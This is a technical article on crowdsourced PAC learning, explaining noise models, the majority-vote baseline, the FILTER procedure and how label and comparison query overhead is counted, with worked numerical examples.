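# Crowdsourced PAC learning with label and comparison queries: how the cost of human feedback is counted

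## Background: learning a classifier from labels that may be wrong

Crowdsourced PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is a theoretical model of machine learning in which a program learns to sort items into two classes by questioning a large pool of people, many of whom may answer carelessly or dishonestly. The program never sees the true labels. It can ask a worker whether an item is positive or negative, and in later versions of the model it can also ask which of two items scores higher on some underlying scale. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) proposed the model, and *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd with Pairwise Comparisons* (Shen and Zeng, 2020) added the comparisons. Both papers count the questions and divide by the number of examples a learner would need in an older theory, where every label is correct.

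### Learning from correct labels

Leslie Valiant introduced PAC learning in 1984. In this model, an unknown distribution D produces instances, which are items to be labeled, such as emails or X-ray images. Each instance has a true label, +1 or −1. The learner receives a random sample of labeled instances and returns a classifier, a rule that assigns a label to every possible instance. It chooses this rule from a fixed collection, the hypothesis class. A classifier's error rate is the probability that it mislabels a new instance from D.

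A finite sample cannot determine the true rule exactly, and occasionally a sample is so unrepresentative that it misleads any learner. The definition therefore includes two tolerances: ε is the error rate the user will accept, and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding it. A learner meets the PAC guarantee if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its classifier errs on at most a fraction ε of instances from D. It must do so for every D, without knowing D.

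For example, suppose the instances are blood-test readings, and every reading above some unknown value t is positive. The hypothesis class is the set of all cut-offs. The learner takes n labelled readings and puts its own cut-off at the lowest positive one, so it can misclassify only readings between t and that point. This gap has probability greater than ε only if all n readings missed the interval just above t that has probability ε. The chance of that is (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn), and therefore at most δ once n reaches (1/ε) ln(1/δ). With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 300 labelled readings are enough. The argument works for any distribution of readings.

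Valiant's original definition assumes that at least one classifier in the hypothesis class makes no error, such as a cut-off that fits every reading perfectly. Theorists call this the realizable case. The crowdsourcing papers keep this assumption, and the difficulty in their setting comes entirely from errors in people's answers.

Richer hypothesis classes need more examples, because more of their classifiers will fit a small sample by luck. The usual measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of instances that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs on a line have d = 1, because a cut-off can make a single reading positive or negative, but no cut-off can make the lower of two readings positive and the higher one negative. Straight lines dividing a plane have d = 3.

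In terms of d, the number of correctly labelled examples that suffices for the PAC guarantee is

m(ε, δ) = K · (1/ε) · (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where K is a constant that does not depend on the problem. Shen and Zeng use the formula in this form, and Awasthi and colleagues give the same expression without naming the constant. Take d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, with natural logarithms and, to keep the arithmetic simple, K = 1. The formula then gives about 4,905 examples. The term with d accounts for 4,605 of them and the term with δ for the other 300. Reliability is cheap, since δ appears only inside a logarithm: a failure probability a hundred times smaller raises the total to just 5,365. Accuracy is expensive. Halving ε to 0.005 more than doubles the requirement, to about 11,200.

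The formula covers every class with a given VC dimension, so it can overestimate how many readings a particular class needs. For the blood test it gives 760, though 300 would be enough. The overestimate is not extreme in general, since Shen and Zeng cite a lower bound of the same form for learners that must return a member of the hypothesis class.

Even when a modest number of examples is enough to learn a good classifier, a computer may not be able to find one in reasonable time. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie*, a survey by Chatterjee (2026), therefore distinguishes learnability, which concerns the number of examples, from efficient learnability, which requires a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Most of the difficulty with wrong labels concerns running time.

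### Scores and halfspaces

A threshold function is a classifier that outputs +1 when a real-valued score f(x) is positive and −1 otherwise. In the blood test, the score is the reading minus t. People answer a label question by judging whether f(x) > 0, and a comparison question by judging whether f(x) > f(x′). Any classifier is a threshold function if its output is used as the score, but then a comparison reveals only whether two labels differ. Comparisons are useful when people can perceive finer differences than the labels show.

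The threshold functions theorists study most are halfspaces, also called linear threshold functions. Each instance is a list of N numbers, the score is a weighted sum of those numbers minus a constant, and the boundary between the classes is a flat surface. Halfspaces over N features have VC dimension N + 1, so d = 10 corresponds to nine features.

Halfspaces are easy to learn from correct labels. Each labelled example places a linear constraint on the weights, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy all the constraints in polynomial time, whatever the distribution of instances. Alman and Patel (2026), in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, trace this result to work from 1989. Slightly richer classes are far harder to learn, even without noise. For the intersection of two halfspaces, every known algorithm took at least exponential time in N until Alman and Patel found one that takes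 time exponential in roughly the square root of N. The crowdsourcing theorems assume an efficient noise-free learner, so they guarantee efficiency only for classes that have one.

### When some labels are wrong

The mildest standard model of error is random classification noise, in which each label flips independently with the same probability η, below ½. The uniformity makes this noise easy to undo. Write h*(x) for the true label, y for the observed one and g(x) for any quantity that the learner wants to average against the labels. Then

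E[y · g(x)] = (1 − 2η) · E[h*(x) · g(x)].

The only effect of noise at rate 0.3 is to multiply every such average by 0.4, so a learner that uses only averages can correct for it. Building on this idea, researchers in the 1990s found polynomial-time algorithms that learn halfspaces to any accuracy under random classification noise, for any distribution of instances.

People rarely mislabel every instance with the same probability, as uniform noise assumes. Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026), in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, observe that crowd workers tend to agree on typical instances and give nearly random answers on ambiguous ones close to the decision boundary. Uniform noise better describes workers who answer without looking at the instance.

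Under Massart noise, each instance x has its own flip probability η(x), which is unknown to the learner and never exceeds some η below ½. Equivalently, an adversary gains control of each label with probability η and may flip it or leave it alone. Learning is harder than under uniform noise at rate η, even though the adversary can only remove errors by comparison. This is because the factor 1 − 2η(x) now varies with x inside the average, so the learner no longer knows what to correct for.

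The gap in difficulty is large. Until 2019, nobody knew an efficient way to get the error rate down to 49% even when each label had at most a 1% chance of being wrong, and even for simple rules that output yes if any of several features is present. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for halfspaces with error η + ε, measured against the noisy labels. That can still be far from the best possible error, because η is only an upper bound on each label's chance of being wrong, and the actual share of wrong labels may be tiny.

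It is also close to the best that a polynomial-time algorithm can do. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, proved that no such algorithm can get the error below a constant multiple of η, even when some halfspace fits the labels almost perfectly. The proof assumes the hardness of Learning with Errors, a cryptographic problem in which one must distinguish slightly noisy linear equations in a hidden vector from pure randomness. More labels would not help, because a polynomial number of them already contains enough information to identify a near-optimal halfspace, and the difficulty is in finding it quickly.

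Agnostic noise, the hardest of the standard models, does not assume that labels come from a classifier in the class with bounded noise added. An adversary may corrupt any labels, up to some fraction, and the learner can only try to come close to the best classifier in the class. For halfspaces, doing even slightly better than random guessing is computationally hard. Diakonikolas and colleagues credit Amit Daniely with showing in 2016 that this is true even when the best halfspace makes almost no errors. Daniely's proof relies on an unproven assumption about random logical formulas.

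*Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) still describes halfspace learning as intractable under both Massart and adversarial noise when the distribution of instances is arbitrary. Recent progress comes from assuming more about the instances. If they follow a Gaussian distribution, halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin can be learned under Massart noise in polynomial time, while other halfspaces take somewhat longer. *Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces* (Neeman, 2026) gives a faster agnostic algorithm for instances spread uniformly over strings of +1s and −1s. Even for Gaussian instances, *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) rules out polynomial-time agnostic algorithms that come very close to the best halfspace, again assuming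 that Learning with Errors is hard.

That assumption came under new scrutiny in November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, the family that includes Learning with Errors. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, the attack exploits extra algebraic structure, and Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices. The 2022 hardness proof for halfspaces uses the unstructured version of Learning with Errors.

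Mazumdar and colleagues mention one exception. The only efficient algorithms they know of that learn general halfspaces under Massart noise to within ε of the best possible error, without requiring Gaussian instances, use comparison queries as well as labels, which makes the problem different from learning with labels alone.

### Asking a second person

With a crowd, the learner can ask another person to label the same instance, and that person may answer differently. Shen and Zeng stress that in the standard noise models, a wrong label stays wrong however often the learner requests it.

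Suppose that 70% of workers are perfect, meaning that they always answer correctly, and that the other 30% answer however an adversary would like. A learner that asks one randomly chosen worker about each instance doesn't take advantage of the perfect majority. Awasthi and colleagues point out that the labels then carry malicious misclassification noise, an older name for Massart noise, here with η = 0.3. For halfspaces and ε = 0.01, the 2019 algorithm guarantees an error of at most 31% against the noisy labels. Diakonikolas and colleagues convert such a guarantee into an error bound of 2η + ε against the true halfspace, which here is 61%, worse than random guessing.

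The majority answer of five randomly chosen workers is wrong with probability at most 0.16, and with 21 workers the bound falls to 0.026. These bounds hold for every instance and every distribution D. They are consistent with the hardness theorems, which concern a learner that cannot ask about the same instance again.

Voting depends on most workers being right about the instance. If they all make the same mistake, collecting more answers does not help, and with no perfect workers the task can become as hard as agnostic learning. Even when most workers are right, the majority vote can be wrong. Over 4,905 instances, an error probability of 0.026 means up to about 130 wrong labels on average, and the bad workers can concentrate them where they do the most damage. The result is again Massart noise, at a lower rate, and linear programming may find no halfspace that fits the sample. Awasthi and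 colleagues reject moderate voting as a complete solution because standard PAC algorithms cannot handle even a little noise if it is unevenly distributed.

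## The model: workers, a trusted expert and what is counted

To compare majority voting with other ways of using a crowd, Awasthi and colleagues set up a model in which the learner has unlabelled instances from D and asks workers about them, picking the workers at random from a large pool. The learner can choose each question based on earlier answers, but it can only ask about instances that came from D, so it cannot make up a borderline case to test workers.

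### Workers and the expert

In this model, worker i is a function g_i that assigns +1 or −1 to every instance. The worker is perfect if g_i agrees with the true classifier on instances from D with probability 1. If P is the uniform distribution over the pool, the fraction of perfect workers is

α = Pr[g_i is perfect], for a worker i drawn from P.

The other functions can be anything. A bad worker may be careless, may swap the two labels, or may answer correctly except on the few instances that matter most. Bad workers may also collude, for example by agreeing on which instances to mislabel.

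A worker with a fixed function gives the same answer every time. Zeng and Shen, who added comparisons to the model, also allow random workers in their follow-up, *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2023). Worker t mislabels instance x with probability η_t(x), which depends on both the worker and the instance. A perfect worker has η_t(x) = 0 for every x, a Massart worker has η_t(x) ≤ η for every x, where η < ½, and an adversarial worker is unrestricted. For example, someone who knows the subject but has a 5% chance of clicking the wrong button on each question is a Massart worker with η = 0.05. The original definition would count that person as a bad worker. In the 2023 paper, α is the fraction of workers whose error probability is at most η on every instance.

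Comparison queries work in the same way. Each worker has a comparison function that takes two instances and returns the one with the higher score, and a fraction β of workers are reliable on such questions. This fraction can differ from the one for labels, and so can the pool of workers. In Zeng and Shen's example, deciding whether a patient needs intensive care takes a specialist, but medical residents may be able to judge which of two patients is sicker. An adversarial worker's comparisons may be inconsistent, such as ranking a above b, b above c, and c above a.

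Notation varies between papers. Shen and Zeng (2020) write the reliable fractions as ½ + α and ½ + β, so a crowd with 70% perfect workers has α = 0.2 in their theorems and α = 0.7 here.

Collusion does limited harm because the learner chooses workers at random and the bad workers cannot influence the choice. If the learner draws k workers, each is perfect with probability α, independently of the others, even if the bad workers coordinate their answers. When more than half of the k workers are perfect, the majority answer is right.

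Finally, the learner can question a trusted expert, whose answers are always correct. Awasthi and colleagues call a question to the expert a golden query, and Zeng and Shen call it a verified query. The learner may ask only a few such queries, since an expert with unlimited time could label the whole sample and make the crowd unnecessary. The learner needs no expert if the crowd is good enough, but when reliable workers are in the minority, it uses the expert's answers to identify which workers to ignore.

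### Counting the questions

Three totals describe how much a learner asks. The number of label queries to the crowd is m_L, the number of comparison queries to the crowd is m_C, and the number of verified queries, of either type, is m_V. The first two are easier to judge in relation to m(ε, δ), the noise-free sample size. This gives two ratios:

labelling overhead = m_L / m(ε, δ)

comparison overhead = m_C / m(ε, δ)

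Awasthi and colleagues call the first ratio, the labelling overhead, the average cost per labelled example. The name is slightly misleading because the denominator is the number of examples a different learner would need, and a crowdsourcing algorithm may draw more instances than that or leave many unlabelled. The overhead can therefore fall below 1, even though labelling an instance takes at least one answer.

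Totals do not show how the work is spread, so Awasthi and colleagues also define the load, the largest number of questions that any one worker must answer. They compare the total and the load to work and depth in parallel computing, where work is the total number of operations and depth is the most that any one processor must perform when there are infinitely many processors. The load is 3 if a learner tests each worker on two questions before asking one real question, and 1 if it never returns to the same worker, though it then needs as many workers as questions.

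Shen and Zeng call a learner query-efficient if the sum of the two overheads is O(1), meaning it stays below some constant however small ε becomes. They call it label-efficient if the labelling overhead also tends to zero as ε does. This overhead tends to zero, for example, when the number of label queries grows only as the logarithm of d/ε, while m(ε, δ) grows at least in proportion to d/ε.

In their 2023 paper, Zeng and Shen add m_V to the sum that must stay constant, without dividing it by m(ε, δ). The number of verified queries must therefore stay bounded as the sample grows without limit. Dividing by m(ε, δ) would make the condition much weaker, because a learner could then have the expert label all 4,905 examples in the earlier calculation and report a ratio of 1.

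A constant overhead can still be large, and it can depend on α and β. Some of the theorems also treat δ as fixed. An algorithm with an overhead of 1,000 at every sample size would be query-efficient, while majority voting is not, as the next calculation shows. But for the crowd in that calculation, majority voting would use fewer queries than that algorithm until the sample reached about 3 × 10³³ examples.

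Unlabelled instances are not counted, and the algorithms can use a lot of them. To simplify one proof, Awasthi and colleagues replace D with an unlabelled sample whose size is of order d/ε², or 100,000 instances for d = 10 and ε = 0.01, before any constant factor. Computing time is not counted either, but it must be polynomial. All label queries count equally, as do all comparisons, however much money or time each one takes.

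### The majority-vote baseline

The simplest complete algorithm in the model is BASELINE, as Awasthi and colleagues call it. It draws m(ε, δ) instances, asks k random workers to label each one, takes the majority label, and passes the labeled instances to an ordinary learner for noise-free data. The only thing left to choose is k, which must be large enough for every label to be correct.

Suppose again that 70% of workers are perfect, and consider one instance. Among k random workers, the expected number of perfect ones is 0.7k. The majority can be wrong only if the actual number is k/2 or less, which is at least 0.2k below the expected number. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent random variables strays from its mean, limits the probability of this:

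Pr[majority wrong on one instance] ≤ exp(−2k(α − ½)²) = exp(−0.08k).

The learner needs all m labels to be right, where m is short for m(ε, δ). By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, here m · exp(−0.08k). This is at most δ once

k ≥ ln(m/δ) / (2(α − ½)²).

For d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, m is about 4,905 and ln(m/δ) is about 11.5, so k must be 144. The total is about 706,000 labels, an overhead of 144. The labelling step and the noise-free learner may each fail with probability 0.05. Keeping the overall risk at 0.05 means allowing each step only 0.025, which raises the sample to 4,975 examples, the votes per example to 153 and the total to about 761,000 labels.

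The number of votes per example grows logarithmically with the sample size because each extra vote cuts the bound on the error by about 8%, while a larger sample gives more chances for error. Doubling the sample requires about nine more votes per example. An exact analysis would also show this growth. If the bad workers always answer wrongly, the majority votes on different instances fail independently, and each must fail with probability of roughly δ/m or less for the whole sample to be labeled correctly with probability 1 − δ. Hoeffding's inequality overstates the number of votes needed. An exact binomial calculation gives 105 per example instead of 144, or about 515,000 labels in total.

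Awasthi and colleagues object to BASELINE mainly because the number of votes it needs per example, k, rises with the size of the sample. But the rise is slow. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the sample about fifteen times larger but only increases k from 144 to 178. In practice the other factor in the formula, (α − ½)², may matter more. If 60% of workers are perfect, k is 575, but if only 55% are, k is 2,299 and the total exceeds 11 million labels.

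Below 50% the method fails altogether, because the bad workers can then outvote the perfect ones.

### Two cheaper schemes that fail

Most of the 144 votes protect against a single bad panel among thousands. Using the same panel for every instance makes those extra votes unnecessary. A perfect worker labels every instance correctly, so if most of the panel is perfect, every majority vote is correct. The learner then needs no union bound over instances, and the panel size k only has to satisfy exp(−0.08k) ≤ δ, which requires 38 workers. The overhead is 38 at any sample size, so the scheme is query-efficient by definition. However, each of the 38 workers must label all 4,905 instances, and more if ε is smaller. Awasthi and colleagues rule this out as infeasible on a crowdsourcing platform, where a worker typically answers a handful of questions. They measure load separately to exclude such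 solutions.

The other shortcut is to accept a few wrong labels. If the user will accept an error rate of ε in the final classifier, it seems reasonable to accept the same rate in the training labels. This takes log(1/ε) votes per example, up to a constant factor, and here it takes 58.

| Scheme | Votes per example | Label queries | Load | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New panel each time, all labels correct | 144 | 706,000 | 1 | None, with probability 0.95 |
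| Same panel throughout | 38 | 186,000 | 4,905 | None, with probability 0.95 |
| New panel each time, error rate ε per label | 58 | 284,000 | 1 | Up to 49 on average |

Even 49 wrong labels can make a noise-free learner fail. Awasthi and colleagues model such a learner as a procedure that returns a classifier consistent with the whole sample, or "None" if no such classifier exists. A learner that doesn't check for consistency may do worse. In the blood test, one very low reading wrongly marked as positive would lower the cut-off to that reading, and the classifier would then label almost everyone as ill.

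For the blood test, this is easy to fix by trying every cut-off and keeping the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. For halfspaces with many features, the hardness results for Massart noise suggest that no efficient equivalent exists in general. The scheme's overhead is also not constant, since log(1/ε) grows as ε shrinks.

### What the yardstick leaves out

Both overheads use m(ε, δ) as the denominator, which is open to question, partly because the constant K in the formula is unknown. If K were 10 instead of 1, the sample would be ten times larger and BASELINE would need 173 votes per example. The total number of labels would rise about twelvefold, but the overhead would change only modestly, so the overhead is more informative than the total when K is unknown.

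The yardstick m(ε, δ) is also for a passive learner, which receives labelled examples at random. Crowdsourcing algorithms choose which examples to have labelled, and this can reduce the number of labels needed even when every label is correct. In the blood test, a learner with 300 unlabelled readings could sort them and find the boundary by repeatedly asking for the label of the middle reading in the remaining range. This takes at most nine labels instead of 300. Part of any saving over m(ε, δ) may therefore come from choosing the questions.

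The difficulty is greater for comparisons. The denominator is the number of labels a learner needs when it has only correct labels, even where the crowdsourcing algorithm also uses comparisons. Shen and Zeng acknowledge that it would be natural to measure against a noise-free learner that has both. They keep the label-only baseline because it shows how many labels the comparisons save, and because nobody knows how many queries a learner with both would need when D is arbitrary. A 2017 result implies that such a learner needs at least on the order of d + 1/ε queries, but whether that many is enough is still unknown.

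The difference could be large. In the running example, ignoring constants, d + 1/ε is 110 and the label-only formula gives 4,905. An algorithm that asked 4,905 questions in total would have an overhead of 1 relative to the label-only formula and about 45 relative to d + 1/ε. Shen and Zeng say that their main results would still hold for a fixed VC dimension if d + 1/ε were the true requirement.

Zeng and Shen later cite the same lower bound as a reason why comparisons cannot, in general, reduce the total number of queries. The bound does rule out an exponential saving like the one comparisons bring for labels, because the total must still grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. But when d is large, the bound is far below m(ε, δ), so it does not rule out a smaller total. It is safer to conclude that their algorithms exchange labels for comparisons and that the smallest possible total is unknown.

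### The question behind the model

Learning from a crowd with an unknown share of bad workers predates this model. In *Vox Populi*, Dekel and Shamir (2009) studied datasets in which each person, or "teacher", supplies only a handful of labels, too few to judge any one teacher reliably. They showed that a simple algorithm can still remove low-quality teachers and improve the training set. The algorithm does not need several people to label the same example.

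Dekel and Shamir (2009), in *Good Learners for Evil Teachers*, set out a similar problem in more detail. They split a random sample among the teachers, so that each instance gets exactly one label. Good teachers label correctly, or as well as the true distribution of labels allows, while evil teachers may answer arbitrarily and collude. Good teachers must supply most of the data, and evil teachers must not know which examples the good ones received. One motivating example is a search engine that learns from clicks, where someone promoting a website may pretend to be many different users. In the later crowd model, this person would lower α by adding bad workers to the pool.

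Their algorithm is a modified support vector machine, a method that looks for a boundary with as few training examples as possible on the wrong side or too close to it. An evil teacher's examples tend to be on the wrong side of a good boundary, which gives that teacher an unusually large influence on the result, so the algorithm limits the average influence of each teacher's examples. In one calculation, 40 teachers label 25 examples each and a quarter of the teachers are evil. A suitable limit then has a probability above 0.93 of leaving every good teacher unaffected.

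Dekel and Shamir's guarantee is weaker than the PAC one. They bound how much worse their classifier does on the good teachers' examples than a support vector machine trained on those examples alone. They do not show that the error can be brought below whatever ε the user chooses.

*Vox Populi* avoids repeated labelling partly on the grounds that it is wasteful, because with a fixed budget every second opinion means one fewer new example. BASELINE, which collects 144 opinions per example, is an extreme case of repeated labelling. *Vox Populi* left open whether a learner could cope with noise efficiently by labelling and learning at the same time, instead of cleaning the data first. Awasthi and colleagues answered that it can, provided that enough of the workers are perfect. Their algorithm still collects repeated labels, but it uses what it has already learned to decide which instances need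 them.

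## Learning while labelling: a constant number of labels per example

BASELINE collects 144 votes on every instance, including the thousands that a mediocre classifier would already get right. Awasthi and colleagues first train a mediocre classifier and use it to look for instances worth more votes. They then take full majority votes only on a few small samples. The method needs a clear majority of perfect workers, and their analysis assumes at least 70%.

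### Three rough classifiers in place of an accurate one

The method depends on a theorem that Schapire proved for another purpose in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990). Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had asked whether a learner that does only slightly better than guessing, with 49% error for instance, can always be turned into one that reaches any desired accuracy. Schapire trained each classifier on a different distribution, because a weak learner run many times on the same distribution may make the same mistakes every time, and a majority vote would not correct them.

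The first classifier, h₁, learns from the original distribution D. The second, h₂, learns from a distribution D₂ that puts half its weight on instances h₁ gets wrong and half on instances it gets right, so h₂ can do better than chance only by learning something h₁ did not. The third, h₃, learns from D₃, which is D restricted to instances on which h₁ and h₂ disagree. The final classifier takes the majority vote of the three. If each has error at most p < ½ on its own distribution, the vote has error at most 3p² − 2p³ on D.

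The proof is short when the classifiers are deterministic and each error is exactly p. Let u be the probability under D₂ that h₁ and h₂ are both wrong, and v the probability under D₂ that only h₂ is wrong, so that u + v = p. Going from D to D₂ multiplies the weight of h₁'s mistakes by 1/(2p) and the weight of everything else by 1/(2(1 − p)). Reversing this, the probabilities under D are 2pu that both are wrong, p − 2pu that only h₁ is wrong, and 2(1 − p)v that only h₂ is wrong. The vote fails if both are wrong, or if they disagree and h₃ is wrong too, which happens on a fraction p of the disagreements. The total error is

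2pu + p · (p − 2pu + 2(1 − p)v) = p² + 2p(1 − p)(u + v) = 3p² − 2p³.

Three classifiers that each erred independently with probability p would give the same figure. The choice of distributions has the same effect as independence, which a learner normally cannot arrange.

Schapire applied the construction repeatedly to reduce an error near ½ to any target, whereas Awasthi and colleagues apply it once. Given enough correct labels, they could train a classifier with error ε directly, but they instead train three with error p = √ε/2. The vote has error at most ¾ε − ¼ε^(3/2), which is below ε. For ε = 0.01, each classifier may be wrong 5% of the time, and the vote is wrong at most 0.725% of the time.

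The less accurate classifiers need fewer examples because the sample size is roughly inversely proportional to the error. In the running example (d = 10, δ = 0.05, 70% perfect workers), an error of 1% takes 4,905 correctly labelled examples. An error of 5% takes 695, even after cutting the failure probability to δ/6 to leave room for the algorithm's other steps. The gap widens as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.0001, the two sample sizes are about 951,000 and 11,600.

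### The three phases

Phase 1 runs BASELINE on a small scale. The learner draws 695 instances, collects 142 votes on each, and gives the majority labels to a noise-free learner, which returns h₁.

Phase 3 is also straightforward, because unlabelled instances are free in this model. The learner draws instances from D, runs h₁ and h₂ on each, and keeps those on which they disagree until it has 695. It asks workers nothing until it has collected them all. If h₁ and h₂ each have error of exactly 5% on their own distributions, they disagree on between 4.5% and 14.5% of D, so this takes about 4,800 to 15,400 draws.

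Phase 2 is the hard one because the learner needs true labels to recognize h₁'s mistakes and build D₂. Schapire's learner received every example with its correct label, so it could keep drawing examples until it found a mistake. A crowdsourcing learner would have to pay for labels on every instance it checked. Half of a 695-instance training set, about 350 instances, must be mistakes, and if h₁ errs 5% of the time, the learner must check about 7,000 instances to find them. Reliable majority votes on all of these would take about 1.2 million labels, well above BASELINE's 706,000.

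Awasthi and colleagues avoid this with FILTER, a screening procedure that uses few labels to pick out instances that h₁ probably misclassified. The learner adds a fresh random sample of 695 instances, most of which h₁ gets right, and collects full majority votes on both sets. It then separates the instances by whether the majority label matches h₁, draws a training set with half its weight on each group, and trains h₂ on it.

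FILTER does not need to be very reliable, because the full vote comes after the screening. If FILTER lets through an instance that h₁ classified correctly, the vote reveals this and the instance joins the group of instances that h₁ classified correctly. The learner wastes about 150 labels on it, but the training set is still clean.

### FILTER

FILTER takes one instance at a time and queries randomly chosen workers for its label, one after another. After each odd number of answers, it checks whether the majority so far agrees with h₁. If so, it discards the instance. If the majority has never agreed with h₁ after N queries, where N is of order log(1/ε), it keeps the instance as a suspected mistake of h₁.

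Suppose first that h₁ is right about the instance. Each worker then agrees with h₁ with probability at least 0.7, and FILTER stops as soon as correct answers outnumber wrong ones. Let E be the expected number of questions this takes when the probability is exactly 0.7 and there is no limit on questions. With probability 0.7 the first answer is correct and one question is enough. With probability 0.3 it is wrong, and correct answers must then make up two steps, each of which takes E questions on average:

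E = 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · (1 + 2E), which gives E = 2.5.

FILTER uses at most 2.5 labels on average on an instance that h₁ classifies correctly, while a reliable vote takes more than 140. FILTER needs fewer because it checks whether workers agree with an existing guess that is usually correct, and in 70% of cases the first worker confirms it.

Now suppose that h₁ is wrong. FILTER makes an error if wrong answers ever outnumber correct ones, even briefly, because it then discards a real mistake. The running difference between wrong and correct answers is a biased random walk. It goes up by one with probability at most 0.3 and down by one otherwise, and FILTER discards the instance if it ever reaches +1. Let r be the probability that this ever happens, again in the worst case. Either the first answer is wrong, or it is correct and the walk must then climb two steps, each with probability r:

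r = 0.3 + 0.7r².

The solutions are 1 and 3/7. The walk drifts downwards, so it has a positive chance of never reaching +1, and the probability that it does reach +1 is therefore 3/7. FILTER therefore keeps each of h₁'s mistakes with probability at least 4/7.

The learner can make up for losing up to three-sevenths of the mistakes by screening more instances at a few labels each. Wrongly keeping correct instances matters more, because there are many more of them and each one kept goes on to a full vote. Awasthi and colleagues choose N so that FILTER keeps a correct instance with probability below √ε, which is 10% here. Five questions are enough in the running example. The probability that correct answers first take the lead after one, three or five questions is 0.7 + 0.147 + 0.062, or about 0.909, so FILTER keeps the instance with probability of about 9.1%.

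If h₁ has an error of exactly 5%, a screening sample of 4,905 instances contains about 245 that it mislabels, and FILTER keeps at least 140 of them on average. It also keeps at most about 466 of the 4,660 instances that h₁ labels correctly. Up to about 700 instances go on to the full vote, and h₁ labels most of them correctly.

FILTER can use far more than 2.5 questions on a single instance, but Awasthi and colleagues show that the total over the sample stays proportional to the number of instances, except with exponentially small probability. Instances that h₁ gets wrong may each use all N questions. Because these are at most a fraction √ε of the sample, they add only on the order of √ε log(1/ε) questions per instance when averaged over the whole sample, which vanishes as ε falls.

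With a weaker majority, FILTER needs more labels and discards more of h₁'s mistakes. The lecture slides *Learning from the Crowd* (Zhang, 2017) give general bounds of at most 1/(2α − 1) labels on average for an instance that h₁ gets right, and a probability below (1 − α)/α of discarding a mistake. With 60% perfect workers, FILTER uses up to 5 labels on average for each correct instance and loses up to two-thirds of the mistakes. With 55%, it uses up to 10 labels and loses up to 82%.

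Shen and Zeng later designed a version of FILTER that relies mainly on comparisons.

### Why a distorted sample is good enough

Which of h₁'s mistakes FILTER keeps depends on how the bad workers answer, so the kept mistakes are not a random sample. FILTER keeps every mistake where the bad workers answer correctly, but loses up to three-sevenths of the mistakes where they agree with h₁'s wrong answer. Bad workers who anticipated h₁'s errors could therefore influence which errors appear less often in h₂'s training data.

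Awasthi and colleagues deal with this through an argument they call super-sampling. Let D′ be the distribution that h₂ actually learns from. Suppose D′ gives every instance at least c times the probability that D₂ gives it, for some constant c > 0. Then every classifier f satisfies

error of f on D′ ≥ c · (error of f on D₂),

because each instance that f gets wrong contributes at least c times as much to the left side. A classifier with error at most cp on D′ therefore has error at most p on D₂. The learner only has to aim for a smaller error on the distribution it has, which multiplies the sample size by roughly 1/c. For h₁'s mistakes, c is about 4/7, so a sample about 7/4 as large makes up for the worst that the bad workers can do.

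This works because some classifier in the hypothesis class labels every instance correctly and the voted labels are almost certainly all correct, so extra examples in one region cannot lead the learner away from the true classifier. In an agnostic problem, where even the best classifier makes some errors, over-representing some instances could change which classifier is best.

The classifier h₁ may also turn out better than planned, leaving too few mistakes to find. Schapire solved this problem by randomly reversing some of h₁'s predictions during training to raise its error to between p/2 and p. Awasthi and colleagues simplify their analysis by assuming that h₁'s error is exactly √ε/2, and they state that the result does not depend on this assumption.

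### The guarantee and the actual number of labels

Awasthi and colleagues prove that, when the perfect workers are a clear majority, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and meets the PAC guarantee with

labelling overhead = O(√ε · log(m(√ε, δ)/δ) + 1).

The load is 1, and the learner never consults an expert. The first term comes from the majority votes, which still need a logarithmic number of labels per instance but cover only about m(√ε, δ) instances, roughly a fraction √ε of m(ε, δ). The second term comes from FILTER, which processes about m(ε, δ) instances but uses only a constant number of labels on each. Once 1/√ε is at least log(m(√ε, δ)/δ), the whole expression is bounded by a constant.

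The running example already meets that condition, since 1/√ε is 10 and the logarithm is about 8.6. The expression inside the O( ) is about 1.9, but the actual overhead is much larger because of the constants the notation omits.

To estimate it, let each small sample contain 695 instances, and let FILTER keep 695 of the 4,905 instances it examines. This sets the unspecified constants in the sample sizes to 1. The number of votes per instance follows from the same Hoeffding bound as for BASELINE, with a failure probability of δ/6 for each round of voting.

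| Step | Instances | Labels per instance | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, majority votes | 695 | 142 | 98,700 |
| Phase 2, FILTER | 4,905 | 2.5 | 12,300 |
| Phase 2, majority votes | 1,390 | 151 | 209,900 |
| Phase 3, majority votes | 695 | 142 | 98,700 |

The total is about 420,000 labels, 40% less than BASELINE's 706,000, and the overhead falls from 144 to 86. FILTER, which uses a constant number of labels per example, accounts for 3% of the total. Almost all the other labels are used for the votes that are a vanishing term in the theorem.

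The same calculation for other values of ε shows how slowly that term vanishes:

| Target error ε | m(ε, δ) | Overhead of BASELINE | Overhead of the three-phase algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 260 | 107 | 289 |
| 0.01 | 4,905 | 144 | 86 |
| 0.001 | 72,073 | 178 | 29 |
| 0.0001 | 950,991 | 210 | 11 |
| 0.000001 | 141 million | 273 | 3.5 |

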